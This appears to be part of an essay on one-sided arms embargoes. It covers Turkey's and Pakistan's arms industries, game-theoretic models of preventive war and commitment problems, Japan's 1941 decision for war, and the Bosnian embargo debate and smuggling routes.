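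Greece already had 39 Phantoms in 1975, and the United States was delivering more. Greece may have been taking advantage of Turkey's weakness, but fear would explain its purchases equally well, because Turkey had just invaded Cyprus.

Turkey found other suppliers quickly. Early in 1975 it bought ten in-service F-104S fighters and spare parts from Italy. West Germany resumed a $100 million aid programme and handed over surplus warplanes and tanks. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, encouraged this because he wanted to keep Turkish forces working for NATO's sake. Part of the American government was therefore helping Turkey get around an embargo Congress had imposed. The purchases were expensive for a country already in economic trouble, and by 1977–78 defence took up nearly 30 percent of the budget.

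Turkey also closed bases to American forces. Congress had hoped the embargo would push Turkey towards a settlement in Cyprus, but the United States lifted it in 1978 without a settlement. Turkish troops stayed, and the island remained divided for decades.

Turkey's arms industry grew much more slowly than its list of foreign suppliers. The army's foundation set up ASELSAN, an electronics company, in November 1975 to make military radios. Ordinary Turks donated money, and one village gave 40 tons of wheat. By the mid-1980s ASELSAN had about 3,000 employees, according to MERIP's *Turkey's Armaments Industries* (1987), and was also making range finders and encryption equipment. Turkey's arms exports rose from $160 million in 1982 to $400 million in 1985, and ammunition for NATO allies made up a large part of them.

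Turkey's largest project began after the embargo ended, when it agreed in 1983 to produce F-16 fighters under licence with the American companies General Dynamics and General Electric. Its factory near Ankara had built 278 aircraft by 2000, of which 46 went to Egypt. The project gave Turkey less independence than the number of aircraft suggests. A manager at the Turkish aircraft company said in 1991 that the company made 70 percent of the F-16's airframe, but that this came to less than 15 percent of the aircraft's total value. In 1998, twenty years after the embargo ended, the Turkish forces still bought only 21 percent of their main weapons systems from domestic companies.

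### Pakistan under the US cut-offs

When Pakistan and India went to war in September 1965, the United States stopped arms supplies to both. The embargo was one-sided in effect because Pakistan's forces relied almost entirely on American equipment, while India had a wider range of suppliers. India also had more factories. Rizvi (1983) points out in *Pakistan Arms Production and Trade* that all sixteen ordnance factories the British had built before independence were on the Indian side of the border. Rizvi believes the cut-off helped persuade Pakistan to accept a ceasefire after 17 days.

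Pakistan opened its first ordnance factory, at Wah, in 1951, but was slow to expand it while American weapons were plentiful. After 1965 it turned to China for arms and help with new factories. The United States did little to stop Pakistan from seeking other suppliers, at least among US allies. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, the embassy advised Washington not to interfere when Pakistan tried to buy equipment elsewhere in the West. It also warned that if the United States supplied lethal weapons to Pakistan, it could lose whatever ability it still had to keep India from going nuclear. This is the fearful-rival argument for a one-sided embargo, in which restraining one side helps to restrain the other. India still tested a nuclear device in 1974, though China's bomb gave it a separate reason to do so.

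A second American embargo in 1971, during the war in which Pakistan lost its eastern half, led the Pakistani government to review and expand its arms production plans. It built a complex at Taxila to overhaul tanks. Chinese factories were to supply all the components at first, but the project office soon began replacing Chinese components with Pakistani ones, according to The Friday Times' *Higher than the Himalayas*. By the early 1980s Pakistan was self-sufficient in small arms and ammunition and could rebuild tanks and aircraft. It still depended on foreign suppliers for its most advanced weapons, and bought F-16s from the United States when relations improved after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

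In October 1990 the United States again cut off arms to Pakistan, this time without a matching ban on India. American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device, and President George H. W. Bush declined to do so. The United States held back F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. During the 1990s Pakistan obtained ballistic missiles from China and missile technology from North Korea. In May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons, about two weeks after India did.

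Pakistan's nuclear programme caused the 1990 cut-off. Pakistan had started its weapons work in 1972, after losing the war with India, and India's 1974 test greatly strengthened the case for it. The earlier embargoes may have contributed by showing Pakistan that its main ally would not supply it in a war. Pakistan's missiles are a better example of substitution, because they could carry warheads that it might otherwise have put on the F-16s. But India was building missiles too, so Pakistan would probably have wanted them anyway.

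The embargoes did not end the arms race between India and Pakistan. Smith reports that the two countries were one of the better fits for Richardson's equations, with each country's military spending responding to the other's from 1962 to 1997. The relationship seems to have broken down around the time both openly became nuclear powers. Pakistan meanwhile replaced its earlier dependence with a dependence on China, which supplied 82 percent of its arms imports between 2019 and 2023, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Armed by China*.

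### Would these countries have built the industries anyway?

Turkish leaders often credit the embargo with creating their arms industry. President Erdoğan did so in a 2018 speech reported in Parikiaki's *Erdogan* (2018), and Durmaz, a Turkish army officer, reaches much the same conclusion. This account appeals to a government because it presents a humiliation as the start of a success.

Embargoes only partly explain why Turkey and Pakistan built up their own arms industries. Turkey decided to expand its arms production in a 1970 modernisation plan, and founded its aircraft company, TUSAŞ, in June 1973, a year before the Cyprus landings that led to the American embargo. By 1972 its air force and navy had foundations to raise money for arms production. Turkey also had a financial motive, because foreign grants and cheap loans no longer covered the cost of modern weapons. Greece, which faced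 no American embargo, founded a state aerospace company in 1975 and a small-arms company in 1977. Pakistan wanted to save foreign currency, develop its wider industry and sell arms to other Muslim countries. Rizvi treats these aims as reasons separate from the embargo, although the currency shortage became serious only after the 1965 embargo, when Pakistan had to pay cash for weapons it had previously received as aid.

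Turkey may also have begun building its defense industry before the embargo because it feared one. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson sent Turkey a letter warning it not to use American weapons in Cyprus, and Durmaz traces the industry's foundations to that letter. If he is right, some of the early preparations that seem to be evidence against the embargo's influence were a response to the threat of one.

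The best evidence that the cut-offs mattered comes from the years before them. Turkey had built aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s but dismantled that industry in 1959, when American arms were pouring in. Pakistan neglected its factory at Wah for the same reason. Generous supplies had made domestic production look unnecessary in both countries, and Turkey's plans of 1970–73 had led to hardly any production by 1975. Both countries gave domestic production much higher priority once the supplies stopped.

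But an embargo also deprives an arms industry of foreign help. Turkey's arms production grew fastest with foreign licences and partners. It slowed in the 1990s, when Switzerland, Norway and Germany imposed new embargoes and the United States a partial one, according to The National's *How Turkey's defence industry has gone from strength to strength* (2024). In *The Relation of Economic Sanctions with Domestic Production*, Sen and Ozveren likewise doubt that later American sanctions on Turkey, under a 2017 law called CAATSA, would stimulate domestic production in the short term as the 1970s embargo had. An embargo seems to help domestic production most when it convinces a government that it must build its own weapons and then ends, or when another country will supply the technology.

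The best-known cases, embargoed countries that now export weapons, also make substitution look easier than it is because they exclude countries that never managed to build a factory. South Africa and Iran built large arms industries under embargo, but like Germany, they already had money, engineers and factories. Liberia had none of these, and its government kept buying from smugglers.

The embargoes on Turkey and Pakistan most likely sped up the growth of arms industries that both countries already had reasons to want. The industries still came much too late to replace what the embargoes had taken away. Turkey's aircraft were grounded within months, while its first F-16s came more than a decade later. Until its factories are working, the restricted side is weaker than it expects to become, and its rival may also expect it to grow stronger.

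## What a one-sided embargo does to peace bargaining

A government whose rival is about to recover from an embargo has to decide whether to settle, wait or fight. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer to agree on roughly the division a war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats their failure to agree as the central puzzle about war. An embargo is relevant to this puzzle because it changes who would win, and both sides often know about the change in advance.

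### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields an income of 1 a year. Both value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on. With this discount factor of 0.9, the territory is worth 10 today. If A and B fight, the winner keeps the whole territory for good, and the war costs each side 1.

When the two sides are evenly matched, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each. Any deal that gives A between 4 and 6 is better than war for both. This set of deals is the bargaining range, and its width of 2 equals the combined cost of the war.

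If a permanent embargo on B raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, fighting is worth 7 to A and 1 to B, and the bargaining range moves to between 7 and 9 for A. The range is as wide as before, so a lasting imbalance still permits peace, but on harsh terms for B. B would get between 1 and 3, when it could have had 4 to 6 without the embargo.

In this simple version, the side that would lose from a change is always better off conceding than fighting, however much its opponent demands. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds this hard to reconcile with history. In 1939, for example, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell looks for an explanation in the parties' inability to trust each other to keep agreements.

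### An embargo that is about to end

Suppose that everyone expects the embargo on B to end next year, and that B will then rearm fast enough to cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5. Fighting now is worth 7 to A.

To avoid a war, B can give up all of this year's income, which is worth 1 to A. But from next year B will be able to get 4 by fighting, and it will reject any deal that gives it less. That leaves at most 6 for A, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to A today. A attacks because it can get 7 by fighting now.

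B would willingly promise A more, because a war now would leave B with only 1. Both sides would be better off if A received 7.5 and B 2.5. But once B has rearmed, it will have no reason to keep such a promise, and A knows this. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a side that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later. The result is a preventive war, which Levy's *Preventive War* defines as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in power. As Fearon points out, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so A may go to war even if it does not expect B to attack.

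Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side receives what it could get by fighting, here 10 − 7 − 1 = 2. B's value for fighting rises from 1 today to 4 next year, and that 4 is worth 3.6 today. The shift is 3.6 − 1 = 2.6, which is larger than the surplus, so no deal can hold.

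A smaller shift would make a settlement possible. If A's later chance of winning is p, A can get up to 1 + 0.9 × (10p + 1) from peace. This equals 7, the value of war to A, when p is about 0.57, so a deal is possible if A has a 0.6 chance of winning after the embargo ends. Larger losses from war could have the same effect. If each side lost 2 from fighting instead of 1, war would be worth 6 to A, while peace could be worth up to 7.3 even with a later chance of 0.5.

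The threshold of 0.57 is optimistic because it assumes B will let A have the whole surplus in later years. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the offers and keeps the surplus. A can then expect only 4 from next year on, so peace today is worth at most 4.6 to A. A deal holds only if A's later chance stays above about 0.77, so even a slight easing of the embargo could bring war. The gap between the two thresholds shows how much depends on who has more bargaining power in later talks, though neither is a forecast. In the debate over lifting the Bosnian embargo, opponents warned that the Serbs would attack before the new weapons arrived.

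The same arithmetic can also justify an embargo. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that sanctions can smooth shifts in power that would otherwise lead to war. If B is growing stronger for its own reasons, such as rising oil income, an embargo that holds A's later chance of winning at 0.6 removes A's reason to attack. They add that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them, so a target's gaining ground does not prove that the sanctions failed. This is reasonable, but it also gives the sponsor of any disappointing embargo an excuse that is hard to test.

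### An embargo that has just begun

When an embargo begins, only the restricted side has a reason to attack quickly. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched today, but a new embargo will reduce B's chance of winning to 0.2 by next year as its spare parts run out. Fighting now is worth 4 to B. From next year, A will be able to get 7 by fighting, which leaves at most 3 for B. Peace can give B at most 1 this year plus that 3 discounted by 0.9, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. This is less than 4, so B attacks while its weapons still work.

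B's decision depends on how well it expects the embargo to work. If smuggling and new suppliers kept its later chance at 0.25, peace could be worth up to 4.15 and a deal would be possible. This may be one reason Turkey, which soon found other suppliers, did not start a war in 1975. Its troops also already held the part of Cyprus it wanted.

Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* draws a similar lesson from McCormack and Pascoe's model. It reports that moderate sanctions reduce the risk of war, but sanctions that are too weak leave the military balance unchanged, and very severe ones may drive the target to arm faster or attack first. Its example of a well-judged embargo is the American embargo on Iran during the Iran–Iraq war, which left Iran with only 12 of its 500 helicopters working. Losses on that scale are hard to call moderate. Iran was also already fighting a war that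 Iraq had begun, so Iran not attacking the United States is weak evidence that the embargo was well judged.

### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan is the best-known example of a restricted side that struck first. It had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States, which had been supplying about four-fifths of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets, and by August its officials were releasing no money for oil purchases. Britain and the Dutch colonial government took similar steps.

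At the end of July the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for two years, or 18 months if it went to war. An imperial conference on 6 September decided that Japan should be ready for war by late October if diplomacy failed. In November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil, among other conditions, but the United States also wanted Japanese troops out of China. Neither government could easily trust a compromise, because the United States could have cut off the oil again once its navy was larger, and Japan could have used the oil to prepare a later attack. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its invasion of South-East Asia.

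The political scientist Dale Copeland interprets Japan's decision to go to war as a desperate preventive move. He argues that Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline because restrictive trade policies dating back to the Depression would cut them off from resources. In his account, Japan had already been losing confidence in foreign trade for a decade by the time of the oil embargo.

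The embargo probably did not cause the war by itself. On 2 July, before the oil cut-off, an imperial conference approved the advance to the south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan also had a reason to fight early even without the embargo. Congress had voted for a vast expansion of the American fleet in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's size in late 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. Above all, Japan's army refused to give up its gains in China, and more oil would not have settled that dispute.

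The case also differs from the worked example in that Japan did not have an even chance of defeating the United States. Its leaders hoped that the Americans would tire of a long war and accept Japanese control of the region. Fearon lists the 1941 war among those that people often explain by one side's misjudgement of the other's willingness to fight. This explanation is compatible with the preventive one, since a country that expects to decline has more reason to bet on its opponent's weakness.

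The oil embargo's main effect was probably on when Japan went to war. The Japanese navy could calculate how long its oil would last, and seizing the oilfields in the Dutch East Indies became urgent. Few arms embargoes leave the restricted side able to capture the source of the goods it has lost, although a similar question arises with Taiwan's chip factories and the possible sabotage of AI projects.

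### Holding out for rescue

The restricted side may also refuse a deal because it hopes that outsiders will lift the embargo or send troops. Suppose B is under embargo and believes there is a 70 percent chance that outside help will arrive early in a war and restore its chance of winning to 0.5. B then puts its overall chance of winning at 0.41, which makes fighting worth 3.1 to it. If A does not believe that anyone will come, it insists on at least 7. That leaves B at most 3, so B fights.

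If A shared B's expectation, A would value fighting at only 4.9, and any deal that gave A between 4.9 and 6.9 would be better for both sides than war. B's hope of rescue therefore improves its terms if A thinks the hope is justified, and leads to war if A does not.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman calls the problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people who are covered tend to take more risks. He argues that the prospect of humanitarian intervention encourages weak groups to rebel, or to reject the terms on offer, even when they expect the state to take revenge on civilians. Kosovo is one of his main examples. Leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army later acknowledged knowing that their attacks on Serbian forces would bring reprisals against villagers. NATO intervened in 1999, after the reprisals had drawn the world's attention.

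Critics of the theory, including Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams, doubt that the hope of rescue explains many rebellions. Intervention is rare, so a group that cannot survive without it would be reckless to count on it. Repression is often reason enough to fight. Kosovo's Albanians relied mainly on non-violent resistance for most of the 1990s and got little outside help. The rebellion grew after Albania's government collapsed in 1997 and looted army rifles became cheap, which would have made an uprising easier whatever NATO was likely to do.

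Kuperman's argument seems more convincing about groups already at war under an embargo than about why groups rebel. When the embargo's sponsors openly debate lifting it, as American politicians did over Bosnia, the restricted side has a specific reason to wait rather than settle. The sponsors cannot solve this problem by ruling out help, because the other side would then have less reason to offer decent terms.

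### Guessing how much gets through

Smuggling makes it hard for either side to know the military balance. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.2 if the embargo is tight and 0.4 if arms are getting through. B knows which is true, while A thinks there is a 70 percent chance the embargo is tight. A can demand 7, which B will accept in either case, or 9, which B will accept only if it has no smuggled arms. If B has them, it will reject the demand for 9 and fight a war that is worth 5 to A.

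Demanding 9 gives A an average of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8, which is better than a certain 7, so A makes the higher demand and accepts a 30 percent risk of war. It would do the same whenever it thought the embargo was more likely than not to be tight.

B could avoid the war by proving that it has the weapons. Saying so would prove nothing, because B would say the same if it were bluffing. Showing the weapons might expose its suppliers and help A close the supply route. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had claimed this, and revealing the war plan would have spoiled the plan.

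The restricted side can misjudge the balance too. It may be counting on shipments it has paid for but will never receive, or on a neighbour that is about to close its border. It also has to guess how much the embargo will weaken its forces over the coming year, and its generals may have little experience to base that guess on.

Uncertainty of this kind probably explains the outbreak of wars better than their length. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years of fighting each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength. An embargo may slow this learning, because a new smuggling route or a sudden crackdown can change the balance of strength unnoticed. If hidden strength were a common cause of war, leaders should sometimes read an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own chances of winning are lower than they thought. Fearon admits that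 he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker, but the people who choose war may gain from it even when it leaves their country worse off. Powell shows that a ruling faction may reject a good settlement if victory would make it more likely to stay in power. Japanese politicians in 1941 had reason to worry about staying in power, because army officers had murdered several leading statesmen in a failed coup five years earlier.

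The worked example also leaves out the cost of keeping an army in peacetime. If deterring an enemy is expensive every year, a war that removes the enemy may look cheaper. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. An embargo can ease this pressure on A, which needs fewer arms to deter a weaker B. It increases the pressure on B, which has to pay smugglers' prices for its defence.

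The example also leaves out the embargo's sponsor, since it assumes that the embargo starts or ends on a date neither side can influence. In practice, the sponsor watches both sides and may offer to lift the embargo once they sign a peace agreement. This gives B a reason to sign, but it recreates the danger of an embargo that is about to end, because A knows that B will rearm after the signing.

Even a fuller model would not predict which disputes end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The numbers in the example are therefore best used to identify which kinds of embargo make a settlement harder to reach.

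### Making a settlement hold

One remedy is to lift the embargo gradually. The table shows what happens when A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in one, two or three yearly steps. Fighting at once is worth 7 to A in each case.

| How the embargo ends | A's chance of winning, year by year | Most that peace can give A |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | 0.8, 0.5 | 6.40 |
| In two steps | 0.8, 0.65, 0.5 | 6.76 |
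| In three steps | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 7.08 |

Ending the embargo in three steps is just enough to allow a deal in which A takes all the income for three years and 60 percent of it after that. Postponing the change does not help. If the embargo stays fully in force for two more years and then ends in a single step, A faces the original choice in the last year and attacks then.

The same method works for imposing an embargo. If B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in two steps instead of one, peace can give it up to 4.33, more than the 4 it could get by fighting. But B can use the extra year to stock up and find other suppliers, which may defeat the embargo's purpose.

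An outside power can also guarantee the settlement. Suppose A and B agree to split the income three to one, so that A's share is worth 7.5 and B's 2.5. Once the embargo ends and B rearms, B could get 4 by fighting. The guarantor therefore has to make fighting worth at least 1.5 less to B, for example by promising to fight on A's side or to cut off B's arms again. A must also believe that the guarantor would still be willing to do this years later, possibly under a different government.

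The two sides can instead agree on how many weapons each may have. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength, and shows that in his basic model war never occurs if the two sides can bargain over power. In the worked example, B could accept a limit on its arms that keeps A's later chance at 0.6. Peace could then give A up to 7.3, making a deal possible. B would end up with at least 2.7, compared with 1 from a war today. The Bosnian peace agreement led to limits of this kind, set as ratios.

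Chadefaux finds several historical examples of states limiting their own arms. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because a state that expects a build-up to cause trouble may never start one. This is plausible but very hard to confirm, since restraint of this kind leaves no record.

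Ratios work best for weapons that inspectors can count and governments can divide. A state cannot hand over its officers' experience or its engineers' knowledge, and there is no halfway point between having no nuclear weapon and having one. Economic growth is even harder to handle, because few governments would accept being poorer to reassure a neighbour. Chadefaux also shows that a deal can fail when the rising side cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising side will not sacrifice much now for peace later.

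An agreed ratio also lasts only as long as both sides accept it. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936, five years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

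## Bosnia, 1991 to 1995: an equal embargo with unequal effects

The war in Bosnia also ended with agreed arms ratios, but it began under an embargo that applied equally to all sides. On 25 September 1991 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 713, which banned all deliveries of weapons and military equipment to Yugoslavia. The fighting was then in Croatia, and the Yugoslav government, which controlled the army, consented to the ban. In January 1992 the Council declared that the embargo applied to every state that emerged from Yugoslavia. Bosnia became independent that spring and argued that a ban on a country that no longer existed could not bind a new state, but the Council kept the embargo in place.

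War broke out in Bosnia in April 1992. The government, which drew most of its support from Bosniaks, or Bosnian Muslims, fought Bosnian Serbs who wanted to stay united with Serbia. The Bosnian Croats, backed by Croatia, were sometimes the government's allies and sometimes its enemies.

Serbian officials had been preparing for this war since 1990. Andreas describes in *The Clandestine Political Economy of War and Peace in Bosnia* how security officers and army generals secretly sent weapons to local branches of the main Bosnian Serb party. In January 1992 Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, ordered Serb officers born in Bosnia to return there. The Yugoslav army officially withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May, six weeks into the war, but most of its troops stayed behind with their heavy weapons and became the Bosnian Serb army.

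The Bosnian Serbs inherited a very large stockpile because Yugoslavia had planned for a long war against a Soviet invasion. The National Intelligence Council's *Lifting the Arms Embargo* (May 1994), a declassified memorandum that the US intelligence agencies wrote jointly, estimated that the Bosnian Serbs could fight on for years with these stocks.

The Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, reportedly expected to win in six days. Andreas argues that this confidence made the Serbs more willing to go to war. The handover of the army gave them their advantage, and the embargo then kept the government from buying enough weapons to reduce it.

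### The balance of forces

Zalmay Khalilzad, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, presented estimates from UN and US government sources at a briefing in June 1995. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *The Military Balance in Bosnia and Its Effect on the Prospects* (1995) reproduces them:

| | Serbs, 1993 | Bosnian government, 1993 | Serbs, 1995 | Bosnian government and Croats, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
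| Personnel | 67,000 | 80,000–100,000 | 96,000–105,000 | 220,000–266,000 |
| Tanks | 350 | 85 | 390–450 | 100–135 |
| Artillery | 1,000 | 107 | up to 1,800 | 86–760 |

In 1993 the Serbs had about four times as many tanks as the government and nine times as many artillery pieces, but fewer soldiers. The 1995 figures count Bosnian Croat forces on the government's side, so the increase since 1993 does not show how much the government's own army had grown. The 1995 artillery estimates are also very uncertain. If the Serbs had 1,800 pieces, their advantage could have been anything from about 2:1 to 21:1.

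Estimates of tank numbers varied by source. The National Intelligence Council estimated that in March 1994 the government had only 20 to 30 tanks and the Bosnian Croats had another 40 to 50. The combined total of 60 to 80 is close to the 85 in the 1993 estimate, which may therefore have included Croat tanks.

Norman Cigar, who taught at a US Marine Corps school, said at the same briefing that the Serbs used tanks and artillery to take and hold ground without losing many men. They could not sustain heavy losses, because only about 600,000 Serbs lived in the territory they held and the front was some 1,600 kilometres long. The government, by contrast, had more men than it could arm. A retired Bosnian general told Andreas that in May 1992 it had 35,000 volunteers in Sarajevo and 8,000 rifles to give them.

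The embargo worsened the Bosnian government's shortage of weapons but did not affect the Serbs' shortage of manpower. The National Intelligence Council concluded that the embargo had mainly limited the Bosnian government, with little impact on Croatia and virtually none on Serbia or the Bosnian Serbs. Geography added to the effect, since Croatia had a long coast while Serb and Croat forces surrounded the Bosnian government's territory.

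### The argument over "lift and strike"

President Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 with a proposal known as "lift and strike". The United States would seek an end to the embargo on the Bosnian government and use air strikes to hold off the Serbs while weapons arrived. His secretary of state, Warren Christopher, took the plan to Europe in May. Britain, France and Russia rejected it, and Clinton soon dropped it, though many members of Congress kept demanding that he lift the embargo.

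Supporters of lifting the embargo relied first on self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Defenders of the embargo could argue that the ban and the UN peacekeeping force were such measures, but this reply was weak because Serb forces held about 70 percent of the country and the Council was not prepared to drive them back.

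Supporters also expected a better-armed government to deter Serb attacks and give the Serbs a reason to negotiate. In July 1994 the Bosnian Serbs rejected a plan from the Contact Group (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) that would have left them 49 percent of Bosnia and given the rest to the government and the Croats. According to Khalilzad, the Serbs believed they could gain more on the battlefield than at the negotiating table, and no settlement was likely until the military balance changed. He pointed out that the Afghan resistance had been in a weaker position when the West began to arm it against the Soviet Union.

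Khalilzad also noted that the embargo allowed training, intelligence and even transport helicopters. The United States was giving such help to Slovenia, which was under the same embargo. The Bosnian government was therefore weak partly because its supporters were cautious, and they could have strengthened it without a vote in the Security Council.

Opponents of lifting the embargo feared a Serb attack before the weapons arrived, and they also feared for the peacekeepers. Britain and France had thousands of soldiers in Bosnia, many in places the Serbs could easily cut off. President François Mitterrand told Christopher that the Serbs would retaliate against French troops.

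The air strikes were supposed to reduce the first of these dangers, but US analysts doubted that they could. In *Likely Consequences of Partially Lifting the Arms Embargo* (1993), the DCI Interagency Balkan Task Force, which worked for the director of the CIA, judged that combining light weapons with air strikes would ease the pressure only briefly, because infantry with small mortars were almost impossible to find in mountains and forests. Cigar and Khalilzad were more optimistic because they had tanks and guns in mind. The Serbs would have had to move these along roads to stop a serious attack, and aircraft could hit them there.

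Croatia was the main practical obstacle. Almost every large shipment had to cross its territory, and it took part of the cargo. It was also unwilling to let tanks and artillery through, because the Bosnian government might later use them against the Bosnian Croats. Without Croatia's agreement, lifting the embargo would have brought the government more of the light weapons it could already smuggle in, but few of the heavy ones it lacked. The National Intelligence Council thought Croatia would give way under firm American pressure if it received similar arms itself. The United States would then have been arming two countries, and Croatia was preparing to retake its own Serb-held territory.

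### What US intelligence expected

The DCI Interagency Balkan Task Force's *Likely Consequences of Fully Lifting the Arms Embargo on Bosnia* (1993) predicted that new weapons would improve the government's defences but would not let it regain lost territory without long-term foreign help. It also predicted that the government would probably abandon the peace talks then under way. The National Intelligence Council's memorandum of May 1994 similarly predicted that the fighting would intensify and the war would not end early. It forecast that the Serbs would attack isolated government-held towns and detain UN personnel, and that the peacekeeping mission would collapse.

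The National Intelligence Council's *Ending US Compliance With the Bosnian Arms Embargo* (August 1994) estimated what the Bosnian government would need to retake significant territory without weakening its defences. The estimate included 100 to 200 tanks, 200 to 300 heavy artillery pieces and enough other equipment for six to ten brigades. The army would then need six months to a year of training and logistic support. In the meantime, outside air and ground forces would have to protect Sarajevo and the eastern towns.

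In these assessments, one drawback of lifting the embargo was that a stronger Bosnian government would demand more territory. Many supporters of lifting it saw this as the purpose. A quick peace in 1994 would have left the Serbs with far more land than the Contact Group had offered them, so ending the fighting was a different goal from reaching an acceptable settlement.

By November the analysts were somewhat more hopeful about the government's prospects. Serbia wanted relief from economic sanctions, and in August it had announced a blockade of the Bosnian Serbs after they refused the Contact Group's plan. The Bosnian Serbs were now running short of fuel. The National Intelligence Council's *A Multilateral Lifting of the Arms Embargo on Bosnia* (1994) still predicted that both sides would escalate if the Security Council lifted the embargo. But it also predicted that the balance would shift,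 and the Bosnian Serbs would have to make concessions, if Serbia tightened its blockade and the alliance between the government and the Croats held.

### The challenge at the International Court of Justice

The Bosnian government had meanwhile tried to weaken the embargo in court. In March 1993 it sued what remained of Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, alleging violations of the 1948 Genocide Convention. In July Bosnia asked for ten provisional measures, which are orders that protect the parties' rights until the court decides the case.

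Several of the requests concerned weapons. The Convention obliges its parties to prevent genocide. Bosnia argued that it needed arms to protect its people, so it must be able to obtain them from the Convention's other parties, and those states must be able to supply them.

The court declined Bosnia's request on 13 September. According to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (1993), a summary of the order, the court can address provisional measures only to the parties to a case. On this point, Bosnia wanted a declaration of its rights that would influence other states, particularly members of the Security Council, rather than an order to Yugoslavia. The court also found that it had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention, which excluded the broader argument about self-defence. It repeated an earlier order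 that Yugoslavia prevent genocide and said it was "not satisfied that all that might have been done has been done".

Judge Elihu Lauterpacht voted with the majority but went further, using his separate opinion to question the embargo. Bosnia had appointed Lauterpacht, a British lawyer, under a rule that lets a state with no judge of its own nationality on the court choose one for the case. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (1993), he explained that such a judge must be impartial but has a special duty to see that the court fully considers the arguments of the side that appointed him.

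According to the court's summary, Lauterpacht reasoned that the embargo had led to a marked imbalance in weapons between Serbs and Muslims. A UN investigator had found that this imbalance contributed to the intensity of ethnic cleansing, which Lauterpacht considered genocide. The ban on genocide belongs to *jus cogens*, the small set of rules in international law that no treaty can override. This mattered because states' obligations under the UN Charter prevail over their other treaties, so the Genocide Convention alone could not have overridden a binding Council resolution. Lauterpacht concluded that, to the extent that the embargo contributed to genocide, its continuing validity had become doubtful, and that the Council should know this when it reconsidered the embargo.

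The argument is much stronger as a warning to the Council than as a ground for ignoring the embargo, because it does not settle how large a contribution to genocide makes a resolution invalid, or who decides. If each government could decide this for itself, any supplier could escape an embargo by accusing its client's enemy of genocide. But the Council was unlikely to find its own resolution invalid, and Bosnia had no other court that could do so. The opinion was not binding, and the embargo stayed in force.

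### How weapons got through

The Bosnian government had relied on smugglers from the start. In September 1992, cargo planes from Sudan landed in Slovenia with 120 tons of rifles, mortars, mines and ammunition labelled as humanitarian aid, and chartered helicopters carried the weapons on to Bosnia. The Third World Relief Agency, an organisation in Vienna, sponsored the operation. Andreas reports that the agency passed $350 million to the government during the war, mostly from Middle Eastern countries, and that apparently at least half was spent on weapons.

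Croatia usually kept about 30 percent of each arms shipment to the Bosnian government. When its Bosnian Croat allies fought the government between spring 1993 and spring 1994, Croatia cut the supply sharply, which probably restricted the government more than any UN patrol did. During that year the government relied mainly on old Yugoslav stocks, captured weapons and its own limited production.

Weapons also crossed the front lines. Some accounts claim that government troops around Bihać, an isolated area in the northwest, bought up to 60 truckloads of weapons from the Serbs they were fighting. Smugglers disguised Chinese anti-tank missiles as wounded soldiers and carried them across Sarajevo's airport on stretchers. The government army's wartime commander told Andreas that these missiles were decisive in keeping Serb tanks out of the city. From July 1993 an 800-metre tunnel under the runway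 carried about 20 tons of goods a day.

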